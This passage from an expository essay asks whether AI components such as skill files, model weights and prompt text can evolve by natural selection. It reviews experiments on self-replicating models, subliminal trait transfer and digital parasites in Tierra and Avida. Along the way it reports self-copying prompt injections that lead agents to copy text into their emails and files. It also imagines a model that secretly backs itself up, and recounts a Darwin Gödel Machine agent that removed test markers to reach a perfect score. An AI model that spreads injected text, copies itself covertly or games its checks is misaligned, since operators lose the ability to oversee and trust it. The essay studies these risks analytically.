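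The essay suggests that traits could spread this way faster than models reproduce, through harmless-looking text that somebody posts online. The experiment is better evidence that a developer could pass a trait to its next model by training it on the current model's output, because the experiment's second model learned directly from the first one's output. Text that one model posts online would be only a tiny part of another developer's training data.

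The route is also slow, because no trait is passed on until a developer trains a new model. But if a trait reaches the new model's weights, deleting the text that carried it will not remove it. The copying is mostly incidental, because developers collect documents in bulk and rarely consider them one at a time.

### Text that causes its own copying

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI system that looks for weaknesses in AI models, found prompt injections that cause their own copying. A prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. In the examples OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026, agents copied the injection into their own emails and files, from which it could reach other agents. This happened in simulations, and OpenAI saw no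 effects outside them.

The finding shows that text can spread between agents even when nobody has chosen it and it isn't attached to anything useful. It is much weaker evidence that such text will arise through ordinary copying, because GPT-Red was searching for attacks. OpenAI compared the injections to a computer worm, which is also designed.

Like transposons, the injections can copy themselves only with their host's machinery, in this case an agent that can send emails or write files. Some outside commentators therefore advise companies to limit which agents have such tools. OpenAI's response is to train future models not to reproduce such text.

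Whole models might eventually spread in the same way. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models could soon copy themselves onto devices such as smart televisions, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

Chosen copying and self-caused copying are harder to tell apart when an agent does the choosing. Coding agents already search for models, upload datasets and start training runs on Hugging Face, which puts their traffic at tens of millions of requests, though many of those requests copy nothing. If an agent is running a component that affects its preferences, the component can influence whether the agent installs it elsewhere. A skill containing text that recommends it to people can also influence whether it is copied, but a person's judgement is separate from the skill, while an agent's may not be.

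### Whether the replicator is the model or a pattern inside it

The items listed so far are files and passages of text, but natural selection might act on something smaller. Dawkins called anything that is copied a *replicator*, and regarded organisms as vehicles that genes build and travel in. bturtel applies this to AI and argues that the replicator is the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than the whole model.

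The essay answers the objection that AI models cannot evolve because they depend on people and hardware to copy them. It points out that genes also depend on bodies, and viruses on cells they did not build. This answers the objection well, but it does not show that a pattern of weights can be copied separately from its model. When someone downloads a model, every pattern in it is copied too, so a pattern, like an ordinary gene, can leave more copies only if its carrier does.

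bturtel imagines a model that happens to learn to back itself up in secret. The habit would spread, but so would everything else in that model, and the pattern behind the habit would gain nothing over the patterns beside it. If the backups came at the expense of the model's users and operators, who count as part of the host system, the selfish component would be the whole weight file.

A pattern of weights can do better than the rest of its model only if something moves it into other models. Adapters and training text can do this, and merging can do it in part. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction with two or more parents, but find it considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model, so patterns of weights have few of the opportunities to spread that mating gives selfish DNA. Averaging two parents equally also halves any change found in only one of them, whereas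 a sperm cell either carries the t-haplotype or doesn't.

Traits are also hard to count as replicators. The preference for owls was passed from one model to another through lists of numbers, but different weights might produce it in each model. Lewontin's conditions don't specify how inheritance works, so researchers can ask whether copies inherit a trait even if they don't know which weights produce it.

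Judging whether something has an independent route requires knowing what moves as a unit, which may be less than a file. One author whose work Zhu and colleagues examined took a security-testing skill, moved its code into smaller files, and kept the original description and author credit. Users of the expense-report file might similarly paste its self-promoting line into other skills. The line would then be a separate component, and it could keep spreading even if everyone stopped using the file for expense reports.

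## Whether copied AI components pass on their differences

Components have heritable variation when they differ from one another and their copies tend to keep those differences. A component lacks it if all its copies are identical, or if each new user rewrites it so freely that earlier differences disappear.

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". Training pushes every model towards the same optimum, so Kruijssen proposes adding random changes to the weights. The claim fairly describes models that share a training objective, but it doesn't cover files that people edit by hand.

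Software copies a skill file byte for byte, and variation arises when somebody edits a copy. Gao and colleagues tracked adopted skills and found that almost half changed after adoption. Anyone who copies an edited file gets the edit too. In this respect skill files resemble DNA, which is also copied accurately with occasional changes.

However, an edit is heritable only if people copy the edited version. If every new user installs the original from the registry, an edit in one company's project disappears with the project, much as a mutation in a skin cell dies with the body. Published edits are more likely to be copied. The closely matching public skill files that Zhu and colleagues found, nearly all by different authors, are therefore better evidence of heritable variation than private edits are. They don't show, however, how often a published edit is passed on to further copies.

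### Language models that reproduce

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. In the simplest, an AI agent copies the file that holds its weights and starts a second instance. The copy is perfect, so the model replicates but cannot evolve.

Hintze therefore built small models that reproduce imperfectly, in a cycle of three steps:

1. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the model writes out a short program, which serves as its genome.
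2. The surrounding software runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program.
3. The software prompts the new model, and whatever it writes becomes the genome of the next generation.

A language model picks each character at random from weighted options, so the new model sometimes gets one wrong. These errors are the mutations.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change breaks a program. One had an error in a file name, so the software could not find the trained model. To test whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the models copy but the computer never runs. In one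 mutant, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Hintze then designed a model that copied itself poorly, with only about 5.5% of its offspring exact, to see whether selection would improve its copying. Its genome contained 48 lines that together determined its size and training. A mutation in one of these lines could change the training slightly without breaking the program. Each generation had 100 models with equal computing budgets. Each model used part of its budget to train and the rest to produce offspring, and the software drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring.

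After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%, above the 87% that variant B of the expense-report file needed to stay ahead of its milder rival. Two mutations account for the rise. One made the model slightly larger, and the other raised its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from a model with both mutations. The population nearly failed early on, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

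An earlier run shows that the outcome depends heavily on how parents are selected. Hintze chose them by how few resources their training used, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant had lost its training settings and barely trained, so it used very few. In generation 17 it was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. A measure that counts copies but not whether they are copied in turn, such as a download total, would rank such a mutant very highly.

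### Which parts of a genome last

Even fairly accurate copying does not preserve everything. Hintze gave one line of models a short story to carry. The story did not affect which offspring continued the line. Over 300 steps it shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and its meaning drifted. Another line carried 100 facts in question-and-answer form. After 300 steps, 26 of the entries had mutated and the model could answer only 84 of the questions.

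A third line carried instructions for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Hintze selected this line for its score, and it reached a perfect score after 107 steps. It did so quickly because its training code deliberately kept the model's predictions uncertain for the 64 letters that controlled play. Those letters varied from one offspring to the next, but on average 16 of 20 offspring were identical everywhere else.

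Hintze had to build in this combination of stable copying and variable content, but a skill file already has it. People and software copy the file, so an edit to its instructions for handling receipts cannot break the copying process. The self-copying prompt injections that GPT-Red found are more fragile, because the wording that makes an agent copy them is part of the text that can change.

When Hintze let models pass on their weights directly, nothing protected the copying process. Each model wrote out a program that copied its weights with small random changes and contained the instructions for the block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations accumulated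 so much damage that they died out, which biologists call a mutational meltdown.

Twelve populations at that rate independently escaped by switching mutation off. Nearly all their working models wrote a # in the line of code that made the random changes, so the computer ignored the rest of the line as a comment. From then on, the models copied their weights perfectly and stopped evolving. Selection favours a model that never mutates because it has no broken offspring, even though its descendants can no longer adapt. Hintze tried giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations tested under that rule died out.

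Hintze also tested a real pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. This parent model generated 2 billion tokens (word pieces) of text, and a child model that started with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions on it. This would take about two days on a rented data-centre chip. The child learned to write out the genome almost perfectly, but its margin over chance on standard benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. It retained more of the facts its parent predicted most confidently than of the others. Hintze estimates that teaching a population of 100 children, each with five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

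The models evolved in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million parameters, and an AI system designed their first ancestor. The experiments show that language models can have heritable variation and that selection can act on it, but not that such a lineage would start by itself. Hintze considers evolving large models this way too expensive for now.

### Resemblance in model families

People rather than models do most of the copying on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues measured how closely models there resemble their relatives by comparing their labels, such as licence, language and task, and their longer descriptions, called model cards. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, and the resemblance weakened as more generations separated them. This resemblance is enough to count as inheritance by Godfrey-Smith's standard.

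Unlike in ordinary descent, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each child would be closer to its parent than to its sibling, so the children must be changing in similar directions. Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and about 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Tasks changed in 23% of pairs. Models also tended to lose languages other than English, and a child's model card was about half as long as its parent's.

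If a licence had the same 15% chance of changing at every step, about 52% of lines would go four steps without a change. That is a lot of inheritance, but people and software write these labels, which may be only weakly related to how a model behaves. About 30% of derived models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", so siblings may match because the same tool filled in their descriptions. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it almost certainly inherits much of its parent's behaviour, but only tests of the models themselves could show whether it inherits a particular harmful habit.

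### Traits that pass through training data

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure from the original work on subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it sometimes names the cat far more often than it did before this training.

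Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on context. In one experiment, they trained a student with the standard opening instruction of Alibaba's Qwen models. When they tested it with the same instruction, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instruction, 12.9% did. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so it doesn't require an adapter.

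Horizontal transmission requires the trait to pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers passed between Qwen and another model, OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker than transfer within one model. They measured transfer by counting the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group trained on a neutral model's numbers.

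| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, instead of only from finished text. This way, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A developer can use this method with any model it can run, but text posted online doesn't include the probabilities.

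The student may also end up with a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences among 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. Training also raised the student's preference for related items, often by more than for the teacher's favourite. Not every trait passes on, either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher reworded ordinary sentences instead of continuing number sequences. Two of five animal preferences passed on strongly, two weakly, and one not detectably.

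### How long such traits persist

Selection can act repeatedly on a trait only if the trait survives many copies. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, each generation's rate was on average about 10% lower than the one before. Before this training, the model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

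The average comes from three lines, all of which still showed the preference at the end, but Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its output, and the preference died out. These rates therefore don't predict what would happen with a randomly chosen teacher, let alone with mixed text from many sources.

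The tenth-generation models also seemed to lose the preference entirely when Vo and colleagues removed the opening instruction used in training, and none of the models' answers mentioned owls. But their measured internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original teachers. A developer who tested only the models' answers, without that instruction, would conclude that they had not inherited the trait.

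A trait that slowly fades can still spread if its carriers are copied often enough, but it does not build up into an adaptation while it fades. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humans and a mystical tone, grow when models train repeatedly on their own output (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*). The traits mostly held steady or faded. When models trained on documents they had written, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. The writing usually got worse when a trait grew, and one model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

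Traits grew reliably only under a different kind of training, which rewarded the latest model's answers over the original model's and carried the weights forward between rounds. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. Copying alone therefore rarely strengthened a trait. Traits grew when the training consistently favoured more of them, and developers choose how to train.

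### Text that models rewrite

A model that rewrites texts may push them all towards the same form. Suppose that each rewrite brings a text halfway to a length of 300 words. Texts of 700 and 100 words become 500 and 200 words, then 400 and 250. The difference between them halves with each rewrite, from 600 words at the start to less than one word after ten rewrites. Both texts still leave copies, but the copies no longer differ in length.

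More generally, if each rewrite turns a text with the value *x* into one with the value *a* + *bx*, it multiplies the difference between two texts by *b*. Biologists use the same slope, from a plot of offspring against parents, to measure how heritable a trait is. Differences last if *b* is close to 1 and vanish almost at once if it is close to 0. The value the texts converge on is called an attractor.

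Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by passing 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 LLM rewrites. They compared each text's starting and final values for length, difficulty, positive tone and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). Attractors were weaker when the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and stronger when it was looser, such as to take inspiration from the text. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, so the texts' initial differences in toxicity were less likely to last. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and attractor strength varied among them. An agent that copies a file with an ordinary copy command doesn't rewrite it, so the file's differences are preserved.

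The same convergence happens when models train on each other's text. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models for ten generations, each on text from the generation before. They started some chains from ordinary text and others from artificially regular text, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In both kinds of chain the score rose and then fell, ending at 0.31 and 0.33, although the regular text had started at 0.52. Rare forms disappeared before common ones.

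Guo and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish. If each learner in a chain combines the previous learner's output with its own expectations in the statistically correct way, the result eventually reflects those expectations rather than the original data. Language models are not ideal learners, but the two sets of chains did end up close together. Selection could counteract the loss. The consistent structure lasted when Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could use them, but not when they kept a random 70%.

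Copies can converge on text that is still harmful. If a model tends to add a self-promoting recommendation whenever it rewrites a skill file, that line will appear in every chain, including those that started without it. The line would then be common because of the model's bias, even if no variant had left more copies than another. Removing the worst files would achieve little, since the next rewrite would put the line back. If the model instead tends to cut such lines, they will disappear even from files that spread because of them.

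### Edits made on purpose

People and models usually edit AI components for a reason, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. The theory of natural selection can still apply, even if this editing makes AI evolution a form of design, because Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where differences come from. If a deliberate edit passes to later copies and affects how many there are, selection can act on it. Purposeful editing does change how fast components adapt and in what direction.

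*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. A population grows fastest in the long run if the share choosing each action matches that action's probability of success. In the main example, one action's probability of success suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest behave in the way that suited the old ones.

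Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a line, so the population adapts only as the rare, better-suited line outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals can also pass on what they learn. In each generation, the poorly suited line closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best one. Under agent-directed evolution, that line also tries new variants of its behaviour and keeps the best before it learns. Lo and Zhao calculated that eliminating 99% of the loss in growth caused by poorly suited behaviour would take an average of 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian, and 6.2 under agent-directed evolution with a single new variant per generation.

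The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the right behaviour starts out so rare. The model leaves out mutation, so if no member had that behaviour, the population would never adapt. Learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction in the basic model. These assumptions make the exact figures a poor guide to real systems, but the reason for the ranking is general: a lineage that can improve itself doesn't have to wait for a better one to replace it.

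This means that harmful traits in selfish components need not build up over many rounds of copying. An author who wants more installs could write a complete self-promotion strategy in an afternoon, and someone could remove it just as quickly.

Purposeful editing can also weaken selection between variants by making them more alike. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning has this effect on the two lines, so their growth rates converge. The sibling models on Hugging Face, which tend to change in the same direction, may be an example. When everyone edits towards the same target, that target affects the outcome more than which variant was ahead at the start.

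Lo and Zhao extended the model to cases where learning and search aim at a slightly mistaken behaviour. The measured score keeps improving, but the line settles on the mistaken behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. The population can still recover if some individuals have the right behaviour, because they eventually outgrow the rest, but this can take very long when the mistake is small. With a best share of 60% and a mistaken target of 55%, their formula gives the correct line an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation, compared with about 8% at the start of the main example.

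Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code and pass successful changes to later versions. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. The edit was directed at a higher score, and it made the agent harder for its operators to check. A change like this is close to a selfish component because its harmful effect also improves its chances of being passed on.

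Large models could combine exact copying with edits of this kind. Hintze describes, but did not test, "Lamarckian self-modification", in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of text that it also inherits and alters. This would avoid both the need to teach a child model from nothing and the damage from random changes to weights. People who fine-tune published models already do much of this by hand, and they choose the training text themselves.

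Whether purposeful edits favour selfish components therefore depends on what the editors are trying to improve. Authors who revise the expense-report file to handle receipts better have no reason to add the self-promoting line. But if they revise it to raise its install count, or let an agent do so, the line could appear in the first revision, and every exact copy of that revision would keep it.

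## Self-replicating programs: where harmful variants evolved and where they did not

Heritable variation leads to selection only if some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ (*differential success*). A variant of the expense-report file could become common for four reasons, and only one of them makes it selfish.

Suppose the variant with the self-promoting line is gaining hosts. The line may be useful, because colleagues who read it learn about a tool that saves them time. The variant may just be lucky, for example if someone with a large following happens to install it. The line may be in a file that people want for its currency converter, so it spreads along with the converter (biologists call this hitchhiking). Or the line may gain copies in a way that harms its hosts, which would make the variant selfish.

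To find out, someone could delete the line from half of the copies, chosen at random, and compare the two halves.

| Why the variant spread | How deleting the line affects its spread | How deleting the line affects its hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The line is useful | Slower | They do worse |
| Chance | No change | No consistent change |
| The line travels with something useful | No change | They do as well or better |
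| The line takes from its hosts | Slower | They do better |

Chance and hitchhiking look much the same in this test, but a second test, releasing the file in several unconnected groups of users, distinguishes them. A lucky variant will become more common in some groups and less common in others, while a variant with a good converter will become more common in most of them and will stop doing so if someone removes the converter. Both tests have to follow copies of copies, because a variant can leave many offspring that never reproduce, as Hintze's barely trained mutant did.

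Such tests are hard to run on files that strangers install but much easier in populations of self-copying programs, where researchers can switch off mutation, change one instruction and rerun the same population.

### How parasites evolved in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built to run self-copying programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing but reproduce. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length from their positions, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Its copying procedure then copies the instructions into the block one at a time, and the copy becomes a separate program.

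The first parasites came from a change to a single bit. The pattern 1110 marks the end of the original program, and 1100 marks the start of its copying procedure. When a mutation changed 1100 to 1110, the program treated the start of the copying procedure as its end. It calculated its length as 45 and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying procedure.

The 45-instruction offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra lets a program run its neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. The offspring could therefore use the copying procedure of any complete program nearby, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

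Other kinds of program evolved in response. The names are Ray's.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying procedure |
| Immune host | 79 | With its own procedure, which the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long |
| Later parasite | 51 | With the procedure of an immune host |
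| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own procedure, and with the processor time of parasites that tried to use it |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Only when next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | By capturing control as it passed between two social programs |

When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time goes into making hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved. These programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor because neighbours could share some of their markers.

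The 45-instruction parasite is a weaker example of a selfish element than its name suggests. It uses its own processor time to run the host's code, so it harms the host only by competing for space, as Vostinar, Skocelas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*. It had an advantage because short programs take less time to copy, but a program can be short without being a parasite. The smallest program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. The hyper-parasite fits the definition of a selfish element better because it gains copies by taking processor time from another program, although its victim is also a parasite.

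Ray supplied three things that made this evolution possible. One was variation that programs could survive. Tierra flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contained a bit flipped during copying. It also flipped bits throughout memory at a lower rate. Ray designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate these changes. The language has only 32 instructions, and programs find code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address.

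The second was shared machinery, since any program could run its neighbours' code. The third was competition for space. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and once about 375 copies of the ancestor had filled 80% of it, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that made many errors.

The settings also mattered. Ray studied parasites in detail only in populations where short programs had an advantage, and those populations usually contained many parasites. In several long runs without that advantage, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over.

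Parasites also limited their own numbers. With mutation switched off, the populations of the 45-instruction parasite and its host rose and fell in cycles. When hosts became rare, most parasites were too far from a copying procedure to use it. They made errors and the reaper removed them, which let the hosts recover.

### Parasites that researchers added to Avida

Parasites did not arise on their own in Avida, a system that developed from Tierra. Vostinar and colleagues explain that researchers added support for them in 2011. By design, an Avida parasite lives inside a host program and runs on processor time that would otherwise go to the host.

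Evolution could still change which hosts the parasite infects. Avida programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical calculations. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes a rule by which a parasite enters a host only if both perform at least one of the same calculations. A host that performs only different calculations is resistant, so its descendants become more common, and selection then favours parasites that perform those calculations. Resistance can slow a host's replication, because a program that performs more calculations needs more instructions and takes longer to copy.

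The researchers also set how much processor time a parasite takes, so these experiments show harmful programs getting better at reaching hosts but cannot show whether selection would favour parasites that take more processor time. Something similar could happen to an AI component if somebody wrote a harmful instruction into a file and later edits only made the file work in more agents.

### Replicators that arose from random code

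Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started instead with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. In each round, the software joined many programs in pairs, ran the combined code and split the result in two. Sometimes the code happened to copy one program over the other, and programs that reliably copied themselves this way spread.

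The researchers also divided the population of programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that got the right answers had up to a 100% chance of running with its chosen partner, compared with 30% for a program that failed.

The first replicators to dominate used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for code to solve the arithmetic tasks. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve the tasks, and the population solved fewer of them. Later, a compact replicator took over that needed only a few bytes to reproduce, because it used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The remaining bytes could hold code for the tasks, and the number solved rose again.

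The bulky replicators spread even though they displaced useful programs, but being unable to calculate gave them no advantage. Once a compact replicator without that drawback appeared, it replaced them, like the version of the expense-report file that had lost its time-wasting instruction. This happened even when the researchers removed the tasks, because mutations were less likely to break the compact replicator, but it happened faster with the tasks in place.

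In a comparison experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the software copy the programs, which left all 32 bytes free for calculation. Programs then solved the hardest tasks, cubic polynomials, in 21% to 31% of runs, depending on the task, compared with 4% to 7% when they had to copy themselves. Most AI components are also copied by other software, so all of their content can serve the task.

### The argument that parasites are almost inevitable

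Tierra's parasites could have been a peculiarity of its design. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that evolving replicators will almost always produce parasites. In the simplest case, they consider a molecule with two parts: instructions for making a copying enzyme, and a signal that the enzyme must recognise before it copies a molecule. The argument has four steps:

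1. The signal and the instructions are at least partly separate, so a copying error can delete some of the instructions and leave the signal intact.
2. The shortened molecule can no longer make the enzyme, but enzymes from other molecules still copy it.
3. Shorter molecules take less time and material to copy, so the parasite multiplies faster than the complete molecules.
4. Defences are costly. If a defence eliminates the parasites, molecules without it multiply faster and replace those that have it, and parasites can then return.

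The 45-instruction program in Tierra arose in much this way. It lost its copying procedure but kept what it needed to use someone else's.

Koonin and colleagues also give a condition for keeping a rare parasite out. Suppose that the parasite copies *q* times as fast as the host when there is no defence. A defence of strength *e* divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's by 1 + *αe*, where *α* measures the cost to the host. If both kinds of molecule decay at the same rate, the defence works only if

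(1 + *e*) / (1 + *αe*) > *q*

If copying speed in Tierra depended only on length, *q* would be 80/45, or about 1.78. With an *α* of 0.1, *e* would have to exceed about 0.95, which would roughly halve the parasite's copying rate and reduce the host's by 9%. With an *α* of 0.6, no defence would be strong enough, because the left side could never exceed 1.67. According to a description in the Ars Electronica archive, defence did use processor time in Tierra, because immune hosts measured themselves again before each copy.

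Eric van Nimwegen, one of the paper's reviewers, agreed that parasite-free systems are hard to keep stable, but objected that the paper was not close to a mathematical proof. He also rejected its use of thermodynamics to argue that every defence must use some resources. Koonin and colleagues kept the thermodynamic argument and replied that they did not claim to have a mathematical proof or to cover every conceivable replicator.

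The outcome also depends on how freely the replicators mix. In one model, parasites in a well-mixed population can drive their hosts extinct and then die out, while separate compartments can let both survive. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes a model in which compartments nearly eliminate parasites. Its genes live in simple cells that need a mixture of working genes to grow. When a cell divides, chance gives some daughters fewer parasites than others, and those daughters grow better. Even when parasites started as a quarter of all gene copies and copied themselves 50% faster than the other genes, they practically disappeared after about 16 generations.

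Koonin's argument applies only partly to AI components. A skill file has no copying procedure to lose, so it cannot become a parasite the way the 45-instruction program did.

The separation in the first step does have a counterpart in AI skills. People often choose a skill by its name, description and number of installs, but its usefulness depends on the instructions inside. If somebody damages the instructions and leaves the description alone, people may keep installing the skill until they notice. Like the enzyme, they are responding to a signal that can remain after the useful part has gone.

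The advantage of being short mostly disappears, because a computer copies a long text file almost as quickly as a short one. *q* is then close to 1, and a defence can keep the damaged file out as long as it slows that file more than the useful ones. A self-promoting line could raise *q* well above 1, but a person or a model has to write that line, because deleting text will not produce it. That makes selfish skill files less likely to arise by accident than Tierra's parasites, which needed only a mistake about where a program ended.

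Because storage is cheap, harmful and useful files also compete differently, for users' choices and for the limited amount of text an agent can read at once rather than for space in a full memory. A public registry from which anyone can install anything is close to a well-mixed population, while a firm that restricts its agents to its own collection is more like a cell. If the firm drops collections that perform badly, it may remove harmful files without identifying them. Checking files individually takes time and money, so the assumption that defence uses resources holds here.

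### What computer worms show

Computer viruses and worms have had independent routes of transmission since the 1980s. Boudry, who compares AI systems to domesticated animals, calls these programs a "decades-long natural experiment" in software that spreads by itself. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he points out that they have not taken over the internet, despite having billions of machines to attack, because a whole industry works against them.

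This is good evidence that software can spread for decades without taking over, but it doesn't settle whether worms adapt without human help. Boudry's description of them as "constantly mutating" might suggest that they do, but Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) write in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that every new virus they knew of had been designed by people. Attackers produced more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone.

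Some viruses change their code each time they copy themselves, but Iliopoulos and colleagues stress that only the code's appearance changes. The program still behaves the same way, so security software that recognises its behaviour can catch every version. A new appearance may help one copy get past software that looks for a known sequence of code, but the next copy gets a different appearance, so it doesn't inherit the advantage.

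Selection has still affected which kinds of malware are common. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of changes in malware to the replacement of one plant community by another. He attributes the changes to new computing environments, competition between malicious programs, and the response of antivirus software. Programmers created most of the variation that mutation would supply in nature.

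Worms therefore support the view that independent transmission is not enough for cumulative adaptation. They spread independently, but as of 2011 Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of none that had evolved new abilities on its own. A likely reason is that almost any random change breaks ordinary computer code. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite research suggesting that programs evolve best when 10% to 40% of mutations do not affect how well they reproduce, but code for the x86 processors in most personal computers tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its content.

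Ray gave the same reason for inventing a new language for Tierra. He also worried that if real machine code did evolve, it might produce worms that were hard to eradicate, so he kept his programs inside a simulated computer.

Two earlier systems make brittleness a more convincing explanation. Vostinar and colleagues describe Core War, a 1984 game in which players wrote programs that fought for space in a computer's memory. Many of the programs copied themselves, but always perfectly, so they did not evolve. Core World added random copying errors to the same kind of code. The errors usually damaged the programs, and populations often died out. Tierra had both copying errors and a language that tolerated them, and parasites evolved. All three systems had plenty of copying, but the comparison isn't perfect because Tierra also stopped programs from overwriting one another.

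Cicala and colleagues' experiment shows that brittleness doesn't depend on the language alone, because their replicators evolved in the code of a real processor. Their programs were tiny, and a faulty one could not crash the simulation. In the simplest compact replicator they tested, only four of the 32 bytes did the copying, so a random change to one byte left those four intact seven times out of eight. A worm that has to carry out a precise series of steps on a stranger's computer has much less room for error.

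Even ordinary malware has occasionally survived accidental changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that a random corruption in one virus family, CIH, produced a variant that could still copy itself but that most scanners missed, including some that caught the original. This gave the variant an advantage, but it was one lucky change rather than a series of improvements, and it did not make the virus more destructive. In another case, a fault in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are small programs inside documents. Many could still run because Word often ignored the damaged parts.

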